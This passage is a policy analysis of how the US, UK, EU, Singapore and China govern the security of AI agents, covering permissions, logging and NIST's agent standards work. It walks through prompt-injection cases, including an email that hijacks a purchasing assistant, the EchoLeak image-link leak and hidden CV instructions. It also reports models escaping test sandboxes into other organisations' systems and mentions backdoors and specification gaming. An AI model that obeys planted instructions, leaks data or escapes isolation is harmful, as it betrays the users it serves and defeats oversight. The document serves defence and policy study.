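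Much of the plan's security agenda is research and testing. Under the plan, the military research agency DARPA should lead a programme on robustness to attack, control of AI systems and interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. If the programme succeeds, every connected system that uses the improved models will benefit. CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier models, the most capable at any given time, for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Because these evaluations test what a malicious user could do with a model, they give a firm little information about how a malicious email could affect its AI assistant.

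Two smaller items come nearer to testing whole systems. NIST should publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own missions, and other agencies should invest in testbeds for piloting AI in "secure, real-world settings". The plan leaves it to the guidelines whether an agency should test an assistant with its own mailboxes, shared drives and user accounts. (NIST's work under the plan includes projects on agents that the plan itself never mentions.)

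The planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) could also cover connected systems. Companies in several industries already use such centres to warn one another about attacks. Homeland Security would lead this one for all critical infrastructure sectors. It would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence", which is broad enough to include a malicious add-on or a tool description that changes after approval. Agencies should also share the AI vulnerabilities they know of through existing channels. Those channels can handle at least some flaws in connected systems, since EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, has an ordinary entry number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

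The plan calls for incident response teams to have standards and equipment suited to AI, including "fly-away kits" of portable gear for use at a victim's site. It also calls for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which looks after civilian federal networks, to revise its response playbooks so that an agency's security chief consults its AI chief. That could matter a good deal after a hijacking, because security staff may be able to see which account sent the contract, while the AI staff know what text the model had read and whether it saved any false notes. Both need logs, but the plan does not require keeping them.

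At the same time, the plan would greatly increase the number of connected systems in government. It calls for agencies to give access to frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit. It also calls for the Defense Department to list priority workflows for automation and, once AI can run one of them, to automate it permanently if possible. Automating a workflow usually means letting a model read and change records, so someone in each office will have to decide what the model may read and change. The plan's only guidance on that decision is its general call for secure AI and compliance with existing privacy and data laws.

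### Executive Order 14409

The order responds mainly to the fear that attackers will use advanced models to break into computers. It deals first with making systems harder to break into (hardening). The White House gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security, military and civilian federal systems. CISA had to issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must obey, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, in some cases including frontier models. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget.

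Hardening helps protect a federal AI assistant somewhat, because the assistant runs on the same servers and accounts as other software. CISA could probably also issue a directive limiting what such assistants may open or send, since they are part of federal information systems, but the order doesn't call for one. Even a perfectly patched network would not have stopped the attack on the purchasing assistant, which used an ordinary email and the employee's own access.

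The order's third section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". One example of such a capability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is discovering or exploiting software flaws at scale. The agencies must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify the threshold. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley expects it to move as models improve, because the agencies have to maintain the process as well as develop it. The briefing also contrasts the secrecy of the process with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

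The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model meets the threshold for designation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies must consult NIST's director, among others, on the overall design, but the NSA director is not required to do so when designating a model.

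A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order's text, the period ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, although Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as 30 days before publication. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

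Under its last clause, this section does not authorise a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, so developers can choose not to take part. Breaking Defense points out that the NSA must build and maintain the benchmark whether or not they join. The Congressional Research Service sees three ways in which the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers may decline, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This may make developers feel less free to refuse.

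The benchmark measures how much harm a model could do to other people's computers, not how easily an outsider could manipulate the model. A small model that can't find any software flaws would fall far below any plausible threshold, but it might be easier than a frontier model to hijack with a paragraph hidden in an email. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the testers give a model any tools. Tools may greatly affect the results, since a model that can run code and read the error messages is usually a better attacker than one that can only write text.

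The order mentions agents once, in its fourth section, which covers criminal enforcement. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. This expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a later crime. The provision is clearly aimed at criminals who run their own agents, but a prosecutor might also argue that it covers the stranger who hijacked the purchasing assistant, since he employed someone else's agent. It applies only after someone has taken the data, and it does nothing about attackers whom American police cannot reach.

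### The national security memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, treats AI security more broadly than the plan or the order. It covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. It defines "AI security" as protection "across the AI technology stack", from design through deployment. The stack runs from chips and cloud services through data pipelines and models to applications for particular uses. A mail assistant is such an application, so the definition covers its connectors and permissions, although the memorandum names neither and never mentions agents.

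Two more of its definitions roughly match the division between model-level and system-level controls. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior", which developers do largely through training. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Software outside the model can do much of this. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is designed for both. The definition of incident response covers accidental "data loss or spillage" as well as attacks on models, so a leaked document would count as an incident even if the assistant had only misread a request.

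The memorandum required the intelligence and defence leadership to submit two documents by 3 October: a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices, and standard methods for testing and evaluating AI systems. Either could easily include least privilege for agents, but the memorandum doesn't require it. The baseline practices are to be published after a White House review, so civilian agencies and companies could use them too. The testing methods may remain partly secret, and an annex on sensitive matters will also remain secret.

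Agencies also have to help companies protect the models themselves. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the aim as guarding frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. One named threat is malicious distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and staff vetting.

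The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The main concern seems to be a supplier that cuts off the military. The rule is also useful when a supplier updates a model, because the new version may respond differently to hostile text, and an agency that has to approve the change can first test its assistant again. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

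The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the demand for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance. But the memorandum also requires agencies to speed up their purchases of the newest models and start sharing data and models across separate secure networks. Each new exchange could let planted text spread from one network to another.

### The September accord

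On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should have if they train and deploy frontier models. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks these controls, an independent outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

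The first layer includes a commitment by companies to make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Several signatories had just had that problem. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the OpenAI model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

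In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the model did not stay within bounds, and the isolation around it also failed. A company could meet the commitment by training its models to stay within bounds, isolating them better, or doing both.

The commitment does less for a firm when a stranger hijacks its assistant, since the purchasing assistant entered only systems it was allowed to use. The signatories also don't include Microsoft, which makes the office assistant that had the EchoLeak flaw, or any of the ordinary businesses that choose permissions for their own assistants.

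The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some of the companies had already adopted several of the practices, so the accord may change less than the ceremony suggested. It could still lead to something more specific, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, and the text allows that laws may eventually follow. The companies could choose to take up tools and permissions at those meetings.

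### Whether strategy should concentrate on models

Starting with models is practical because few companies make the most capable ones. Their leaders were able to meet around one table in September. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to let NIST test major new ones. These five agreements cover models that a vast number of products use. No agency could reach similar terms with every hospital, law firm and town council that sets up an assistant.

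Models are also easier to measure than connected systems. Testers can run the same benchmark on each new model and compare the scores with a threshold. A connected system's permissions differ from one office to the next, and an administrator can change them in an afternoon.

Governments usually have a stronger case for stepping in when the damage falls on others. A model that finds software flaws at scale could help attackers break into thousands of organisations that had no say in its release. A firm that gives its own assistant too much access bears much of the loss itself, so it has some reason to be careful. This difference is smaller when the assistant handles patient records or controls a water supply, because patients and residents had no say in its permissions either.

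The main objection is that most organisations that deploy AI never work on the model itself, so a strategy aimed at developers gives them no guidance on the permissions they choose. Thresholds for frontier models don't help much either, since a firm may prefer a cheaper model for routine mail. Current law doesn't provide that guidance either. Duball points out that the liability of developers and deployers is hard to assess without concrete rules, so a firm may not know who would pay for a leak until a court decides.

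Defenders of the current strategy can reply that a strategy sets the direction and agencies supply the detail. The R Street Institute welcomes the Action Plan's attention to cybersecurity and argues that the real challenge is how agencies carry the plan out. A document with more than 90 goals could not specify the permissions of an email assistant, and a list of today's connectors would soon be out of date. NIST issued its call for comment on agent security even though the Action Plan never mentions agents.

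This reply is fairly convincing for the plan but less so for Executive Order 14409. The order names responsible officials, sets deadlines of 30 and 60 days, and even specifies which department pays for its publication, so it could have included a task on connected systems. Deadlines also affect what gets done, because an office as small as CAISI will probably do work the president wants by a set date before anything else.

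The memorandum shows that a strategy could cover connected systems with little extra text. It includes applications in the definition of AI security and gives named officials 120 days to produce baseline practices, without listing any tools or protocols. But its baseline is for national security agencies. A similar instruction for civilian agencies could require them to set rules for permissions, logging and approval before they connect a model to their records. It would not bind private firms, though many might copy it, and it would not reduce the testing of frontier models.

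## How other governments divide the same problem

Other governments' AI strategies are hardly more specific than the American ones about which tools a model may call or whose permissions it may use. The detail is in codes, standards, laws and security advice, which differ in whom they address and whether they are binding. The United Kingdom has the clearest rule on an AI system's permissions, but it is voluntary. The European Union has binding law, but its main security duties for AI systems do not apply until December 2027 and often will not cover an ordinary office assistant. Singapore, China and six cyber agencies from five allied countries, including the United States, have issued advice on agents.

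### The United Kingdom's voluntary code

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update on the national plan of January 2025, counted 38 of that plan's 50 actions as met. The security measures in the update mostly concern models and computers. The AI Security Institute received £240 million and has tested 30 frontier models, and a new research programme covers secure AI computing. The government is also putting AI into public services. It is paying for a tool to speed up planning applications and hopes that decisions will eventually be almost instant. Applicants write much of what such a tool would read, so an applicant could hide an instruction for the tool in a supporting document.

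The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but compliance with all of it is voluntary. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan to write a code and then use it as the basis for an international standard.

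Most of the duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or a system, and system operators, who deploy one in their own organisation or for a client. The firm with the purchasing assistant is a system operator. The company that trained the model and the company that built the assistant around it are both developers, so the Code leaves them to work out how to share the developers' duties.

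Provision 2.6 comes closest to addressing the purchasing assistant's problem. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and system operators must assess the risks and give the system only the permissions it needs to function. A firm that followed this rule would have had to ask why an assistant that summarises mail could open the contracts folder. But a vendor that sells its product as a helper for all office work could argue that it needs access to almost everything. The Code does not specify whether an assistant's function is everything the product can do or only the task an employee has just given it.

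Provision 3.2 requires developers to tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. Indirect prompt injection is an obvious candidate, and the Code's introduction names it as one reason AI needs its own code. Yet the attacks the Code lists for threat modelling are data poisoning and two ways of learning about the training data from a model's answers, all of which work even against a model that has no tools.

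Several other provisions suit connected systems even though the Code never mentions agents. Operators must test a system before deploying it and log what it and its users do. Someone must also reassess the threats after any change to the settings, which would probably cover a tool that the firm adds after a test. However, companies that sell models or components without developing or deploying them are probably out of scope. That could exempt a marketplace for add-ons, even though one of those add-ons might contain the code that copies an employee's passwords.

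In December 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) made the Code a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI changed little of the text, and the definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Companies don't have to follow it, but buyers can now cite it in contracts, and ETSI has a companion document on how to assess whether a system conforms.

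### Advice for a flaw without a complete fix

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, has explained why permissions matter so much. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns engineers against treating hidden instructions as a new version of SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers could fix SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model does not separate them. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The attack tests of 2026 broadly fit this view.

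David C advises assuming that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limiting the damage with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. A rule from a discussion between two developers on X is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger cannot open the firm's contracts, so an assistant reading the stranger's email could not open them either.

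The rule is strict enough that an assistant that had just read a supplier's emailed question about an order could not look up the order, unless the firm designed the system to keep the email away from the model that does the lookup. David C accepts that some uses will have to be dropped, and that a language model may be the wrong technology if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For the uses that remain, David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early failures may reveal them.

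The NCSC gave more specific advice in 2026. In May it said that a person must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives, according to the technology news site DIGIT. On 20 August, after several AI models had taken unapproved actions, it published interim advice for organisations that build or run agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should not rely only on safeguards in the model or the agent framework, which attackers can bypass. For riskier uses, they should isolate the agent and block network connections by default. They should also be able to stop an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The centre is still writing formal guidance to replace this advice.

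### What the allied agencies' guidance adds

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) deals with agents as whole systems and sorts their risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents and tools depend on one another) and accountability.

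One of its scenarios resembles the purchasing assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because every action came from an agent the organisation trusts. Logs that record only which account acted, and not what led it to act, are therefore less useful than they seem.

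In another scenario, someone asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The person isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. The software checked the agent's permissions when it should have checked the person's.

The guidance goes further than the British Code in several ways:

- It ties permissions to the task and the moment. An agent should receive extra access only when a task needs it and lose it when the task ends, and software should check each request again.
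- Designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval. The agent should never make that decision itself.
- An agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to its own logs.
- Vendors appear as a separate group from developers and operators, and each part of the advice names the groups it concerns most.

The guidance's most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. This is hard to reconcile with what governments are doing. The guidance itself begins by noting that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence. The American Action Plan calls for the Defense Department to automate priority workflows permanently where it can, yet two American security agencies have signed guidance that would rule out automating many of those workflows.

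The document also recommends more than 100 practices and gives a small firm little help in choosing which to adopt first. Some are weaker than others, such as using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, since attackers may fool that agent too. The agencies warn that gaps in current testing methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Their advice to limit access and prefer reversible actions makes sense partly because it still helps when tests miss something.

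### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mainly about computing capacity, data, skills and adoption. Here too the security rules are elsewhere, but in the EU they are law, set out in the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. This roughly matches the division between connected systems and models, and each set of rules has its own security article.

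Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must make it resilient to outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Like the American Action Plan, it does not mention prompt injection, but its wording is broad enough to cover it.

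Article 15 would cover David C's example of prompt injection, in which a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs and an applicant adds a hidden instruction to approve their CV for interview. No amount of training is certain to prevent this, so the provider would probably also need safeguards outside the model, such as removing text that a human reader cannot see and having a recruiter check every CV on the shortlist.

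The article would not cover the purchasing assistant, because the Act classifies systems largely by purpose and summarising a company's mail is not on its list of high-risk uses. The number of folders the assistant can open does not change this. European data protection law requires the firm to keep personal data secure, but it has no rules specific to tools or hidden instructions.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Their developers must test them against attack, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its security commitments are mostly meant to stop outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing the model's weights. They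 would do little for the purchasing firm, because the attacker took the supplier contract rather than the weights.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU AI Act, changed the start dates of the Act's high-risk duties. According to Cooley, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin. The law firm Garrigues gives two new dates, one for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses and one for systems that are part of products regulated by other EU laws. The Omnibus did not change when the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, begin, as Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

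| Date | What begins | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | Model developer |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's power to enforce those duties | Model developer |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 15, for listed uses such as education and employment | Mainly the system's provider |
| 11 December 2027 | Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | Product manufacturer |
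| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Mainly the system's provider |

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, may matter more than the AI Act for an ordinary AI office assistant. It applies whether or not a product contains AI. Manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access and fix vulnerabilities. If a vendor sold an assistant that could open every shared folder by default, a regulator could question whether that setting was secure. However, the customer could still widen the permissions later, and a service that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud may fall outside the law.

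Businesses had worried about the original August 2026 date because there were too few standards and technical guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Their concern was justified for security, because every model fails some attacks and a provider cannot know how much resilience is enough until somebody decides which tests a system must pass. The Commission has asked two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the high-risk rules. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, the law presumes that providers who follow it comply with the rules it covers.

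ETSI's standard probably does not have this effect. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. A company could therefore follow all 13 principles and still have to show separately that it meets Article 15.

Critics also object to the Act itself. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus gained time and made mostly cosmetic changes, but left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. For connected systems, how the Act distributes its demands seems a bigger problem than how demanding it is overall. A tool that can only rank job applicants will face the full set of high-risk duties, while an assistant that can read and send a company's entire correspondence may face none of them.

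### Singapore and China

Singapore published its national AI strategy in December 2023, before many organisations used agents, but has since issued guidance on them. In January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before deploying it, and decide when a person must approve its actions. The Cyber Security Agency had already released a draft addendum in October 2025 on how organisations can secure the agents they own. Both texts are voluntary and focus more on deployers than the AI Act does.

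Singapore also hosted an international meeting on AI safety research in May 2026. More than 100 people contributed to the resulting report (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), including staff of official bodies in China, the UK, the EU, Japan and South Korea. The report sets out ten principles for managing agents, the first of which is least privilege. Countries that disagree about much else in AI policy apparently agree on least privilege, at least among experts.

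The report is a research agenda with no legal force. It finds that some principles are much easier to put into practice than others. Systems made of several agents are among the harder cases. But it finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and concludes that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This is uncomfortable for governments that rely on voluntary guidance, including the host government.

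China's government wants agents to spread quickly. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for new smart devices and agents by 2027. The plan calls for better security in models, data, infrastructure and application systems, which is broad enough to include connected systems, but it gives no details. The voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, groups risks by whether they come from the technology, its use or its wider effects on society, and suggests measures against each.

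Chinese officials responded much more concretely to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their mail, files and messaging apps. According to Bengio and colleagues, it and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. In early 2026 China's industry ministry and its national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings and extensive access could expose users to attacks, including hidden instructions and malicious add-ons. Bloomberg reported in March that the authorities had also told state agencies and banks not to install it on office computers.

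The warnings had little to do with any particular model, since OpenClaw works with many models. They are a rare case of a government acting against a connected system because of its permissions and settings. However, they came after a great many people had installed the agent, and they do not set rules for similar products in the future.

### What each approach costs

The table compares the four governments and the allied agencies.

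| | National strategy on connected systems | Where the detail is | Who carries the duty | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Little | Code of Practice, ETSI standard, NCSC advice | Developers and system operators | No |
| European Union | Little | AI Act, Cyber Resilience Act | Model developers, system providers, product manufacturers; some duties for deployers | Yes, but the main duties for systems begin in December 2027 |
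| Singapore | Predates wide use of agents | 2026 framework for agentic AI, draft security addendum | Mainly the organisation that deploys the agent | No |
| China | In general terms | Framework 2.0, warnings about OpenClaw | Developers, service providers and users | Not the framework; state bodies reportedly received instructions |
| Allied cyber agencies | Not applicable | Joint guidance of May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators | No |

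Voluntary guidance costs companies little, and officials can revise it quickly. In August 2026 the NCSC published advice that it already expected to replace, which a parliament could not sensibly do with a law. But guidance mostly helps organisations that already take security seriously. If the purchasing firm never reads provision 2.6, the contract may be gone before anyone asks why the firm's assistant can open the contracts folder.

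European law can bind companies that would not act voluntarily, but it is slow. The first high-risk duties will apply more than three years after the AI Act's publication in July 2024. Agents have meanwhile gone from experiments to ordinary office software. Rules that classify systems by purpose fit agents badly, since the same agent may summarise email and sort job applications. Companies also bear the cost of working out which category their systems fall into.

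A better rule might combine the British Code's content with some of the legal force of EU law. It could require any organisation that connects a model to sensitive records, or to tools with lasting effects, to limit and log the system's access, whatever the system is for. This would cover the purchasing assistant, but also a very large number of small businesses. No regulator has the staff to inspect them all, so the rule would probably work mainly through vendors' default settings and lawsuits after a leak.

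### When developer and deployer fall under different rules

Separate duties for developers and deployers are reasonable because the two control different things. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can make an agent secure, and they say cloud platforms and open-source projects share responsibility. Problems arise when the duties start at different times, differ in legal force or don't apply across borders.

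The EU now has a gap of the first kind. If a company builds a recruitment system on a frontier model, the AI Office can already ask the model's developer how it tested the model against attack. But until December 2027, nobody can enforce Article 15 against the company that connected the model to thousands of strangers' CVs and decided what the system may do with them.

Another gap arises when the supply chain crosses borders. A British firm may buy an assistant from a local vendor who built it on an American model. Under the British Code, developers should pass on information about threats they cannot resolve, but the American company is not obliged to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their results on prompt injection, but the firm can use them only if the vendor discloses which model the assistant uses.

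A deployer can also take on the provider's duties under the AI Act. Mills lists three ways this can happen: selling someone else's system under its own brand, modifying it substantially, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. ETSI similarly notes that system operators can count as providers if they change a system. If the purchasing firm's staff began using their mail assistant to filter job applications, the firm could become responsible for complying with Article 15 once it applies, even though it didn't train the model or write the software.

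This is partly reasonable, since the firm chose the new use and the vendor may know nothing about it. The firm can't retrain the model, but it can restrict the assistant's access and have a person review the results, which are the kinds of control the NCSC recommends. Getting information will be harder. The Act normally requires the vendor, as the original provider, to help with documents and technical access, but this duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A vendor can do this with one sentence in its terms of sale, and the firm would then have to show that the system is resilient without knowing much about how it works.

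A contract can fill part of this gap. A large customer can require its vendor to follow ETSI's standard, name the model, share test results and give notice before changing the model or the tools. But a small firm on a standard monthly subscription usually has to accept the vendor's terms.

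## How NIST turns the problem into guidance and controls

A small firm that has to accept its vendor's terms can often still choose its AI assistant's permissions, and a public checklist would help it choose. NIST is working towards such checklists in stages. In January 2026 it asked the public what makes agents hard to secure, and in May it published a summary of the answers. It has also drafted a common vocabulary for attacks. The last stage is to adapt controls from its general security catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. In late October 2026 NIST still listed the controls for agents as planned work.

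### The questions NIST asked

NIST published its request for information on 8 January 2026 and accepted comments until 9 March. It sorted the risks that are new with agents into three classes:

- Attackers may feed the model hostile data, either by poisoning its training data or through indirect prompt injection while it is in use. The stranger's email to the purchasing assistant is an example.
- Someone may have deliberately built a backdoor into the model. A firm could download a free model that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in a document.
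- A model that nobody has tampered with may still harm security. It may pursue the wrong objective, or meet the letter of its goal in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. An agent told to clear a backlog of support requests could close them all unanswered.

The boundaries between the classes are loose. The request groups data poisoning with prompt injection, but NIST's announcement four days later put it under the use of insecure models. The difference hardly matters for prevention, because a limit on what the assistant can open works whatever caused the model to try to open it. It matters more after an incident, because the firm has to find and delete the hostile message in the first class, replace the model in the second, and rethink the assistant's instructions and permissions in the third.

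The questions came in five groups:

- Threats: which risks are unique to agents, how they vary with tools and hosting, and what changes when several agents work together.
- Security practices: which controls work, how mature they are, how to patch an agent, and where existing cybersecurity guidance does not fit.
- Assessment: how to find weaknesses during development, detect incidents after deployment and judge the security of one particular system.
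- Deployment environments: how to restrict what an agent can reach, monitor it there and undo what it has done.
- Other considerations: where government help and research are most urgent, and how other countries approach the problem.

The fourth group comes closest to the purchasing assistant's problem, and in it NIST asked about "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions. These can restore a deleted file or cancel an order, but they can't bring back a contract the assistant has already emailed to a stranger, so confidential data needs protection beforehand.

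NIST also named nine questions for respondents with little time, including those on restricting an agent's environment and undoing its actions. It left out the questions about what documentation model developers should give to companies that build agents, and about people who deal with an agent without using it, such as a stranger who writes to a purchasing department that has one. Nine questions is a reasonable limit, but this selection may have led to fewer answers about the gap between developers and deployers.

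The request lists zero trust architecture and least privilege among the safeguards that organisations have begun to use. Under zero trust, software checks every attempt to gain access, even from inside the organisation's own network. Other safeguards on the list are new, such as an instruction hierarchy, in which the model learns to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything it reads in a document. NIST also mentions agent designs with trusted models, which may include the arrangement in which one model plans the work and another, without tools, reads the mail.

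### What the scope leaves out

NIST wanted comments only on systems that have lasting effects on the outside world. It therefore excluded chatbots and retrieval-augmented generation (in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input), unless the system acts autonomously or the comment bears directly on agent security. It also excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, a subject its draft guidelines on misuse already touch on.

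The restriction kept the request manageable, and several of its questions would make little sense for a chatbot. But a system can leak data without doing anything its designers would consider an action. Suppose an assistant only answers questions, using a firm's files and incoming email. An email contains a hidden instruction to add a picture to the assistant's next answer and put a number from a confidential file in the picture's web address. The model only writes text, but when the employee's computer loads the picture, it sends the number to the attacker's server. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant allowed data to leak in a similar way.

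A read-only system can also do harm through the people who trust it. Someone who can edit one page of a supplier directory could make the firm's chatbot give out a false bank account number. An employee would then make the payment herself, so no tool call would appear in any log.

A vendor's update can also turn a chatbot into an agent. By then the firm has decided which documents the chatbot reads and whose access it uses, so advice that begins with agents comes too late to inform those decisions, which the firm may never revisit.

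The gap is more in this round of evidence than in NIST's whole programme, because NIST also plans a set of controls for assistants based on language models. But it will have to draw on other evidence for those controls, since respondents to the request had little reason to write about such assistants.

### What the answers said

NIST published its analysis of the responses in May 2026 as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worry about these threats is holding back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

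The purchasing assistant leaked the contract using the employee's own access, which shows why the controls need adapting. A check suited to agents would also have to consider whose words led to a request.

Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks, including its control catalogue, rather than build a separate one for agents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups also asked NIST to map any new guidance to what it has already published.

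This agreement is better evidence of what companies would accept than of what would protect them, because the analysis collects opinions and doesn't test any controls. Those who respond to a federal request are also not typical of those who run assistants. Large vendors and trade associations have staff to write responses, while a purchasing department that pays monthly for an assistant probably doesn't know about the request. Companies that have already paid to comply with NIST's frameworks also have a commercial reason to prefer more guidance like them, although they may well be right.

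### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched a wider programme on 17 February 2026, before the comment period had closed. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* justifies the programme by arguing that agents are only useful if they can work with outside systems and internal data, and that without confidence in agents, companies may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

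NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the Initiative's three strands. In the strand on standards, industry does most of the writing. NIST hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, then produces voluntary guidelines that industry can use in its own standards. It also works with other agencies to keep the United States a leader in international standards bodies.

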